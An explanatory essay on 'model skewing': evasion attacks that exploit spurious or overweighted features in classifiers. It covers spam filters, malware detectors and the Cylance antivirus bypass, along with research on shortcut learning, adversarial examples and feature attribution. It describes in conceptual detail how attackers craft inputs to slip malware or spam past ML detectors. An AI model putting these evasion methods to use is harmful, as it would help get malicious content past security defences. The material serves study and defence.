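# Model skewing through spurious features, and why accuracy tests miss it

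## What does it mean to skew a model through its spurious features?

Here, model skewing means steering the output of a trained machine-learning model by changing its inputs. The attacker works out which properties of an input the model relies on too heavily, then adds, removes or alters them, leaving the model and its training data untouched.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, gives a simple example from email spam. A spammer had noticed that when the same attachment part appeared several times in one email, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer put an extra part at the front, where no recipient would see it, and filled it with reputable domains in the hope of getting past the filter. Bursztein calls this a variation on keyword stuffing but does not report whether it worked.

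A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate. Other code first turns each email into features, numbers that record, say, how many links it contains or whether a given domain appears in it. The classifier works from these numbers rather than the email itself. Features can be of many kinds. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied detectors for malicious PDF files. One of them, SL2013, checks a file for 6,087 different paths through the tree of objects inside it. Another, PDFRate, uses the file's size, author name and creation date, and the positions and counts of certain keywords.

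During training, an algorithm goes through examples labeled with the right answer and adjusts the model until the model's answers mostly match. In the simplest design, a linear classifier, training sets one weight for each feature. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. (Gmail in 2018 ran a large linear classifier alongside a deep-learning one, a reputation system and a few techniques that Bursztein kept secret.) A deep network has no single weight for a feature such as "reputable domain", so the feature's "weight" can only mean how far the output moves when the feature changes. The spammer acts later, during inference, when the finished model is used on new inputs.

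Spam is, roughly, unwanted bulk email sent to get something out of the recipient. The sales pitch and the link to the shop are core features, which matter to the right answer because of what the task is. A spurious feature is correlated with the right answer in the collected data but doesn't make it right. For example, links to reputable domains are correlated with legitimate mail because banks, newspapers and colleagues include them, but an advert for fake watches is still spam if someone adds those links. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features, works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere.

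A spurious feature can still be useful. When there is no adversary, reputable domains may be decent evidence, and a filter that gave them a little weight would do no harm. The problem arises when a feature is overweighted, meaning that it influences the output more than its relevance to the task justifies. How much influence is justified is partly a matter of judgement.

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Tong and colleagues mention malware detectors whose accuracy at times exceeds 99%. But if reputable domains are associated with legitimate mail in the training data, they will be in the test set too, so a classifier that relies on them can still score well. The spammer's message comes from a different source. Any difference between the data a model is trained on and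 the data it is later used on is a distribution shift, and the spammer creates one deliberately by stuffing an email with reputable domains.

Other tests measure the model's dependence on spurious features more directly. In an insertion test, the tester adds a suspected spurious feature to inputs without changing their correct answer (for instance, adding reputable domains to known spam) and counts how often the output changes. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature it handles worst, which here would probably be spam that contains reputable domains. The attacker cares about the attack success rate, the share of manipulated inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. To find spurious features, someone who has the model can use feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output.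 Someone who can only query the model can train a surrogate model, a copy fitted to the original's outputs, and study that.

### The name

Most security writers, including Bursztein, use "model skewing" for something else. The same overview classes the invisible attachment as an "adversarial input" and reserves "model skewing" for attempts to pollute training data and so shift the classifier's learned boundary between good and bad in the attacker's favour. Its example is again Gmail, where spammer groups tried at least four times, on a large scale, to do this between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as not spam.

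The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes standards and lists of software risks, takes the same view. Its draft top-ten list of machine-learning risks (OWASP, 2023) defines model skewing (ML08) as manipulating the distribution of the training data so that the model behaves in an undesirable way. In its example, someone who wants a loan sends a lender's system false feedback about which applicants it approved in the past, and the lender updates its model on that feedback. The list has separate entries for manipulated inputs (ML01) and data poisoning (ML02), though ML02 is hard to distinguish from ML08 because both describe an attacker who tampers with training data.

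The security vendor Link11 uses the term more loosely. Its glossary entry, *Skewing*, covers both manipulated training data and manipulated inputs. The entry first describes an attacker studying which patterns are crucial to the model's predictions, which is close to the meaning here.

Standard taxonomies would classify the invisible attachment as evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks on a model's predictions into poisoning, which happens during training, and evasion, which happens after deployment. It traces evasion of spam filters back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and also Lowd and Meek, showed that crafted messages could fool linear classifiers. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a newer guide than the top-ten draft, has an example that fits skewing well.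 An attacker adds a word to a phishing email, and the model no longer classifies it as phishing even though its message is unchanged.

Skewing is a type of evasion that works through overweighted features. Evasion includes any input crafted to produce a wrong answer, whatever makes the model vulnerable to it.

### When an attacker can exploit a spurious feature

An attacker can exploit a spurious feature only if it meets three conditions, and many don't. Changing the feature must move the model's output across the decision threshold. The attacker must be able to make the change easily. And the change must leave the attacker's purpose intact, so that the spam still sells and the malicious program still runs.

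Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a formal treatment from which one can read these conditions off. They separate the problem space, which holds real objects such as emails and programs, from the feature space, which holds the lists of numbers computed from them. Write z for the object, T for the attacker's changes and x′ for the features of the changed object T(z). The classifier gives each class i a fitness score hᵢ(x′) and picks the class with the highest. To get the object into a target class t, the attacker needs

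max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(x′) − hₜ(x′) < 0,

which just says that the target class outscores every rival. An attacker who wants a safety margin can ask for a result below −κ, for some chosen κ above zero.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints: the attacker must be able to make the changes, the changes must preserve the object's relevant behaviour, the result must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the changes must survive any processing that comes before the model. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading malware detectors, still uses the same four. Two of them fit within the three conditions above. Surviving processing is part of the threshold condition, because a change removed before it reaches the model can't move the score. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize an earlier attack on Android malware detectors because it only added entries to the app's manifest, the file in which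 an app declares its permissions, and a check for unused permissions could remove them. Plausibility matters to the attacker's purpose whenever someone will inspect the result. The Gmail spammer avoided this problem by putting the domains where recipients would not see them.

Suppose a linear filter calls a message spam when its score reaches 2, an advert scores 5, and each reputable domain added to the advert subtracts 0.4. Seven domains lower the score to 2.2, which is still spam, but an eighth lowers it to 1.8 and the advert gets through. Now suppose the filter records only whether a message contains any reputable domain. Eight domains then subtract 0.4 in total, the same as one. The feature is still spurious and just as easy to add without changing the sales pitch, but it no longer gets the advert through on its own. SL2013's features are yes-or-no features like this one.

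Changing one feature of a real email or program also changes others. If every added domain counts as a link, and the filter adds 0.1 to the score per link, the spammer needs eleven domains instead of eight. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products "side-effect features". Knowing a weight isn't enough to build an attack, partly because of these side effects and partly because feature extraction can rarely be reversed. An attacker may know which feature values would fool the model but have no way to build an email or program that produces them.

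Many features outside the message take too much time or money to exploit. Suppose the filter gives generous credit to mail from an account with years of clean history. That history does not make today's message legitimate, but enough credit would carry an advert past the threshold with its text unchanged. To get the history, the spammer needs years of good behaviour or somebody else's account. Bursztein reports very active black markets in accounts and internet addresses, which he attributes largely to services limiting how often any one account or address can act. Whether a feature can be changed cheaply therefore depends on the attacker, since one may be able to afford a price that another cannot.

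A detector might weigh JavaScript heavily when judging a PDF, even though harmless PDFs can contain scripts too. An attacker can easily delete the JavaScript from a malicious PDF, but the attack itself may be in the script. Tong and colleagues point out that removing a JavaScript tag may break the malicious function, while inserting many instructions that do nothing leaves it working. They call a feature conserved if the attacker cannot change it on its own without compromising the malicious function. They also found that traditional statistical methods do not identify conserved features. This seems right, because how strongly a feature is associated with malware in a dataset doesn't show whether a particular piece of malware needs it to run.

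The attacker has to test whether the altered object still serves its purpose. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same, so Pierazzi and colleagues count the original and the altered object as equivalent if they pass an agreed set of tests. EvadeML, an automated attack that Tong and colleagues ran against PDF detectors, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file. It checks each variant against the detector, then runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for suspect files, to see whether it is still malicious.

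Attackers can meet all the conditions at once, and in bulk. Pierazzi and colleagues altered Android malware by automatically transplanting code between apps. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they showed that an attacker could evade DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a hardened version of it, with a few minutes of computation per app on average. Sometimes one trick works on many inputs, as with the universal bypass researchers found for Cylance's malware detector.

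There is less evidence of attacks by actual criminals, and the attacks that have been found look crude. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

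### Neighbouring attacks

Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Skewing needs no access to training, because it exploits a dependence the model already has.

A backdoor attack involves both stages. The attacker tampers with training so that the model learns to react to a chosen trigger, such as a square of white pixels, and later presents inputs that carry the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. A backdoor trigger and an overweighted spurious feature could look much the same to someone who sees only the outputs, since adding either one flips the answer, but the backdoor was put there deliberately. OWASP treats prompt injection, in which the attacker feeds a language model manipulative instructions, as a separate category because evasion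 works through data and not through commands.

Imperceptible pixel attacks, like skewing, happen at inference. The attacker typically runs an optimisation that changes pixels by tiny amounts until the classifier changes its answer, while a person still sees the same picture. A skewing attack can make large, visible changes, as long as they don't alter the correct answer or defeat the attacker's purpose. The distinction between the two is not sharp, however, because one proposed explanation of pixel attacks is that image models rely on non-robust features, which do not match human perception.

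## Why do models come to depend on features that do not define the answer?

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the stars and moons elsewhere, its accuracy fell to random guessing, so it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape.

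At least three rules fit those training pictures: one uses shape, one uses location, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. The pictures don't show which rule the researchers intended. All three rules also pass a held-out test, and only a change in the data separates them. Which rule a network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the location rule. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting more data rarely helps, because the regularity usually comes from the world, as with cows, which do stand on grass most of the time.

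Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, give a formal definition based on pairs of inputs. For a task with two classes, a feature is any property that takes exactly two values. A core feature has the same value on two inputs exactly when their right answers are the same. To decide whether feature A is a shortcut relative to feature B, collect the pairs that differ in A but agree in B, and separately the pairs that differ in B but agree in A. On each collection compute

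S = (share of pairs given the same output) − (share of pairs with the same right answer).

A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A < S_B, and the shortcut bias is (S_B − S_A)/2.

When B is a core feature, this bias is the average of two error rates. In the spam example, let A be "contains a reputable domain". Suppose a filter gives different verdicts on 30% of the pairs that differ only in A, where the verdicts should match, and the same verdict on 10% of the pairs that differ only in B, where the verdicts should differ. The bias is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. A filter that used only domains would have a bias of 1, and a perfect filter would have a bias of 0.

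Li and colleagues prove that a core feature is never a shortcut relative to anything else, and that any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to the core feature. The shortcut in the second theorem may just be the model's own output, which usually takes two values and so counts as a feature. An attacker needs a feature that someone can identify and change, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

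### What training rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use a very simple loss to show what this favours:

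L = −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f f(x)) ].

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, f(x) is the value of feature f on input x, w_f is its weight, b is a constant, and E is the average over the data. The slope of L with respect to w_f is −E[y·f(x)], so each training step raises a feature's weight in proportion to how well the feature agrees with the label on average. No term in L depends on whether the feature is relevant to the task. The losses used in practice are more complicated, but they also depend only on the model's outputs and the labels.

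When the core feature is noisy, a spurious feature carries extra information about the label, so a classifier that ignored it would be less accurate on data from the same source. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that classifiers also rely on spurious features when the core feature alone is enough. You can tell a cow from a camel by its shape, yet classifiers trained on photographs use the grass and sand in the background. There are several explanations for this, and more than one can be true.

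### Simple features win early

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which any one feature could be used to classify every example correctly, and they controlled how complicated each feature was. In the simplest feature, positive numbers mean one class and negative numbers the other, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate along the number line, so separating five slabs takes four cuts.

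The researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which removed its information about the class. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but did not change when they shuffled all the slab features, even with 249 slab features and only one simple feature. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the researchers removed the simple feature.

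The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten zero to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten one to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

The mechanism is easiest to see when the slab feature has three slabs, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 and +1. Early in training the weights are small and random, and a weight grows if raising it reduces the average error. Every example pushes the weight on the simple feature in the same direction. On the slab feature, the pushes from examples at −1 and +1 cancel out, and examples at 0 have no effect. The weight on the simple feature therefore grows first, and soon that feature classifies every example by a wide margin, leaving little error to correct. For a network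 with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output), Shah and colleagues prove that the slab weights barely move from their random starting values.

This bias can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. In another experiment, the simple feature gave the right answer only 95% of the time, while the seven-slab features always did. The networks still used the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right, although they could have got 100% by using the seven-slab features.

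These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious features tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers rely on semi-synthetic data because there is no rigorous general definition of a feature. They define the bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that it occurs in them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also hurt some groups without any shortcut, even in balanced data, when one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

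### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, attribute the network's failure to learn the core feature later in training to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With two classes, an example's cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer. The example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m).

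At the start, m is about 0 and the pull is 0.5. Suppose the network then learns to use colour, and colour alone raises m to 4. The pull drops to 0.018, about 28 times weaker than at the start. The network now classifies the example correctly, so the example contributes little to any further learning, including learning to use shape.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening the stronger of two coupled features reduces how much a network learns about the weaker one. Their proof covers a network that behaves linearly in its weights and separates two classes. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

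The researchers' main illustration is a task that separates coloured digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, while a network trained on grey images got 73.0% on the test. They then added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps examples from dropping out of training, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned colour, and when given only colour it did as badly as the ordinary one, at 9.4%. It did better on the full test images because it had also learned shape.

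That result supports the mechanism, but the test has two flaws. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so in training the digit agreed with the label only 75% of the time and colour was the better predictor. A model trained with any loss would probably depend on colour to some extent. The researchers also tuned the penalty using the test images, which is impossible when nobody knows the spurious feature in advance.

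Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit the whole book by learning the arrows. They argue that the harm comes from never learning chess, not from learning the arrows.

### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether a classifier would still put weight on a spurious feature if every complication were removed. In the tasks they study, the core feature completely determines the label, and the spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core feature within each class. Much of their theory concerns the max-margin classifier, the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training example. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights of any linear classifier that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.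 Under some conditions, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier with enough training.

This classifier puts weight on the background because some examples are harder than others. If every cow had core value +1 and every camel −1, it would ignore the background, even with nearly all the cows on grass.

In this invented example, x is the core feature and s is the spurious one, which is either +1 or −1. Most examples in class +1 have s = +1, and the hardest of these has x = 0.5. The few minority examples have s = −1 and x = 2. Class −1 has the same examples with the signs of x and s reversed. A classifier that uses only x needs a weight of 2 to give the hardest example a score of 1 for its correct class, so its squared weights add up to 4. A classifier with weight 0.8 on x and 0.6 on s gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct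 class, and its squared weights add up to only 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. This is the smallest total that meets that condition, so the second classifier is the max-margin classifier.

| Example of class +1 | x | s | Core-only score, 2x | Max-margin score, 0.8x + 0.6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, majority | 0.5 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy, majority | 2 | +1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Easy, minority | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard, with s flipped by an attacker | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |

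Both classifiers are perfect on the training data. An attacker who can flip s makes the max-margin classifier misclassify every example of class +1 with x below 0.75, but has no effect on the other. This calculation depends only on the hardest example in each group, not on the number of majority examples. If the training data had included one minority example at x = 0.5, the weight on s would have been zero.

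Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. It arises because a large group is likely to contain more hard examples than a small one. They found that the weights needed to separate real image data grow with the number of images, but they can only guess why. In their theorem, r is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority divided by the size needed to fit all the examples, using only core features in both cases. The spurious weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the example, r is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the bounds are 0 and 3, which is a loose range around the actual weight of 0.6. As the minority shrinks towards nothing, r goes to 0 and the lower bound rises to 1.

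A statistical skew comes from stopping training in finite time. In the earlier case without hard examples, the max-margin classifier ignores s. If s agrees with the label 90% of the time, all examples have about the same loss in the first steps, so training pushes the weight on s up in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 for x. Later steps undo this very slowly, because the loss and its slope have become tiny. The influence of s relative to x shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

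To show this effect separately in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced image dataset and duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies don't change which example is hardest, so there was still no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced dataset still depended more on the spurious feature. For linear models in these easy tasks, the two skews fully explain the dependence, which disappears without them. The researchers expect further causes for deep networks on real data.

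### Predictive features and available ones

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). Earlier work had often conflated the two, and they criticise the theory of gradient starvation for combining them in its concept of "strength".

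The researchers built inputs from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, each spread across 100 input dimensions. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. They varied how well the shortcut predicted the class, and made it more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. They then measured how much a trained model relied on the shortcut and subtracted how much the statistically best classifier would. The difference is a useful measure of skewing because it excludes any reliance that the shortcut's predictive value justifies.

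When the core feature and the shortcut were both 90% predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times, this bias towards the more available feature grew as the researchers added layers. Linear models showed little of the bias, but one hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also prove, for very wide two-layer networks and with some approximations, that nonlinear networks have the bias and linear ones don't.

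In a version with pictures, the colours of a circle and a square represented the two features, and a feature's availability was the size of its shape. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the answer less well. This may partly explain why image models rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

The finding about linear models is compatible with the example above, where a linear classifier was easy to skew, because the two results concern different causes. Hermann and colleagues varied how prominent each feature was in the input, while the geometric skew comes from which hard examples happen to be in the data.

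All these experiments used networks that are small by the standards of 2026, and most examined a model only after training. Li and colleagues tracked the dependence during training. On coloured digits, their network picked up colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches (the number of examples used for each training step) reduced the shortcut bias. In their theory, training favours the shortcut when each step uses the whole dataset, and the core feature when each step uses a small random batch. The theory makes the strong assumption that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the seven-slab experiment, where no choice of batch size or learning rate got the networks to use the better features. Perhaps seven alternating slabs are much harder to find than the shape of a digit.

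### How few examples it takes

A network can pick up a rare pattern as well as a common one like grass behind cows. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 training images and added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or faint random noise, to a handful of images from one class. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a threshold, which was 0.1 for a task with ten classes. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered training images produced a clear increase.

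Three images may still be too few for a working attack, because a probability can rise by 0.1 without changing the answer. Networks that had never seen the pattern in training were already somewhat less accurate on test images carrying it, because strong noise damages an image anyway. Accuracy on such images began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered training images. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely moved, and it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the networks trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

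The researchers also tested natural patterns, using photographs labeled with both an object and a setting, such as autumn or water. They removed all images of one setting from the training data except a few showing one type of object. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make the network significantly more likely to label other things in that setting as that object.

Such a small amount can be enough because, in these experiments, no training image of another class has the pattern, so nothing in training penalizes using it. This is the extreme case of geometric skew, in which the minority group is empty. Gradient starvation would instead suggest that the network learns little from the pattern, since it can classify the altered images well from their ordinary content. Availability may explain why the network learns the pattern anyway, because noise spread over the whole image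 generally had more effect than a small mark in one corner.

### The link to adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial examples are images whose pixels have been changed imperceptibly. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these attacks often work by altering features that predict the label. They call a feature useful if it agrees with the label on average (E[y·f(x)] > 0). A useful feature is robust if it still agrees after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed, and non-robust if it doesn't.

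"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether non-robust features were enough to learn from. The researchers altered each training image very slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabeled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, since an image labeled "cat" might still look like a dog. The researchers trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

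With new classes chosen at random, the network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network learning from the visible content would do worse than chance. The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

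Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the tiny changes might also carry faint traces of robust features. Using only robust features, Goh trained a simple linear model on the randomly relabeled CIFAR-10 images and reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set, above the 10% expected by chance. The same method gave 6.81% on the version with fixed wrong labels. So these traces explain part of the first result, but Goh found no sign of them in the second.

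In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed image changes that fooled one network but rarely fooled others trained for the same task. They worked on the target network 98.6% of the time but on a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Changes made by a standard attack carried over 52.1% of the time. A network trained on images altered by Nakkiran's method, with fixed wrong labels, classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so the changes contained nothing of general use. Some adversarial examples therefore come from quirks of a single network. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and said they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause.

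Eric Wallace raised another possibility, that the new network was copying the old one through its labels. The team replied that this only works if the old network's features are useful. They gave the example of a model that links green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new model trained on its labels would learn the same link, and would get some real frogs right because of it. This suggests that a copied model can inherit the original's spurious features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation of adversarial examples, in which networks represent more features than they have units.

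Non-robust and spurious features overlap but are not the same. Training rewards the use of both because they predict the label, and an attacker can exploit both. A feature is non-robust if tiny changes to the input can reverse it, and spurious if it isn't part of what makes the answer correct. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that non-robust features occur reliably in real-world data, not just in one training set. A fine texture in an animal's fur could be non-robust yet still be a property of the animal. A faint trace left by one hospital's scanner would be both non-robust and spurious. The grass behind a cow is spurious but quite robust, since no imperceptible change will remove it.

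## How are overweighted features found by someone who can look inside the model?

Anyone with a copy of a model can inspect its features, run it on any input and trace the calculation to the output. An antivirus model may run on the customer's own computer, in which case every customer has a copy.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could make malware look harmless to an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance. The product used a neural network to score program files from −1000 (most malicious) to 1000 (most harmless). According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the researchers studied the model that came with the product and found a way to get its score for any file.

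The software computed about 7,000 features from each file. Some were simple, such as the number of sections in the program, and others took more work, such as which of 3,523 date ranges the file's timestamp fell into. The network turned these features into a single score. A separate whitelist could then override the score if the file was similar enough to one of a few dozen known families of programs.

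The researchers first considered making malware resemble a whitelisted program, but dropped the idea because the similarity depended on thousands of features, some extremely hard to change. Instead they looked for a few easily altered features that had a large effect, and settled on strings, the runs of readable text inside a file. The software looked up each string in a large table and adjusted the features when it found a match. Anyone can add text that a program never uses, whereas reducing the number of sections in a program takes work specific to that program.

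The table stored the strings only as hashes, which are numerical fingerprints, so the researchers could not read which strings mattered. However, one entry in the whitelist had the name of a popular online game. They reasoned that Cylance might have whitelisted the game to correct a mistake and later retrained the model to classify it properly, leaving the model biased towards the game's text. When they added text from the game to a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, the copy's score rose from −852 to 999.

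This confirmed that the text had a huge effect, but it didn't show that the whitelist was the reason. Skylight added in September 2019 that text from many other games worked just as well. The model may have given too much weight to text that is common in commercial games, regardless of the history of that one whitelist entry.

The researchers also ran altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped the files. Sources disagree on how often the method worked. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), gave two figures, and the trade publication SecurityWeek gave another in *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*.

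| Who gave the figure | Files tested | Share that passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Top ten malware of May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files, with the text added several times | 88.54% |
| SecurityWeek, reporting Skylight's claim | The 384 files | Over 83% |
| CERT/CC, on the reported success rate | Not specified | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal testing, according to CERT/CC | Not specified | 50% |

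The figures between 83% and 89% may describe the same experiment with different amounts of added text. Cylance's 50% is harder to compare because the note doesn't describe the files or the method behind it. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

Adding the text several times raised the scores further, to an average of 750. Unlike SL2013's yes-or-no features, Cylance's seem to have changed with every match, so an attacker could compensate for a stubborn file by adding more. (A monotonic classifier, whose malware score cannot fall when someone adds content, would have blocked this trick.)

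BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it got past one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". The company added controls to the parser, the code that extracts features from a file, to detect tampering and keep it from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when some features become "proportionally overweight", and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Each change makes it harder for a feature to meet the conditions for exploitation described earlier.

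CERT/CC expected the repair to block the strings Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder, but it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgment on the success of attacks against similar neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars, not on tests of the repaired product. It also said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. The attacks on PDF and Android detectors described earlier suggest that file structure does not make them much harder.

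The company then asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to test the repaired product. SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's techniques and some others, and the product detected every variation, according to BlackBerry Cylance's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019). The announcement doesn't give the number of files or describe the additional techniques. That same month, Skylight reported that its bypass still worked on the home edition. Both reports may be right, because SE Labs had tested the enterprise edition, which Skylight could not check.

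### Integrated gradients

Cylance's engineers had defined the model's features, so Skylight could go through them and look for a weak one. Many neural networks take raw bytes or pixels instead, so an investigator has to work out which parts of the input matter. Feature attribution is meant to help with this.

For a linear model, multiplying each feature's weight by its value shows how much the feature contributed. The nearest equivalent for a deep network uses the gradient in place of the weight. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. But this method can miss a feature completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input x, whose output equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the calculated contribution of x is zero, even though x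 is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, xᵢ is the value of feature i, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′). A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line.

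Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from properties they thought any attribution should have. One is that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, that feature must receive some credit. Another is that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. The researchers started from these properties because they could not find an experiment that reliably separated a bad attribution method from a good method applied to a bad model. If a heatmap highlights the background of a photograph, for example, either the method or the model could be at fault.

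### What attribution found in a malware detector

*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) applied integrated gradients to MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs directly from their bytes. The version they studied reads the first megabyte of a file.

A Windows program starts with a DOS header, which exists for compatibility with a much older operating system. Modern Windows uses only two values in it. The COFF header and the optional header come next and tell Windows how to load the program, followed by sections containing the code and data. The researchers used an empty file as the baseline. They rejected a file of zeros as not neutral because MalConv gave it a 20% probability of being malware.

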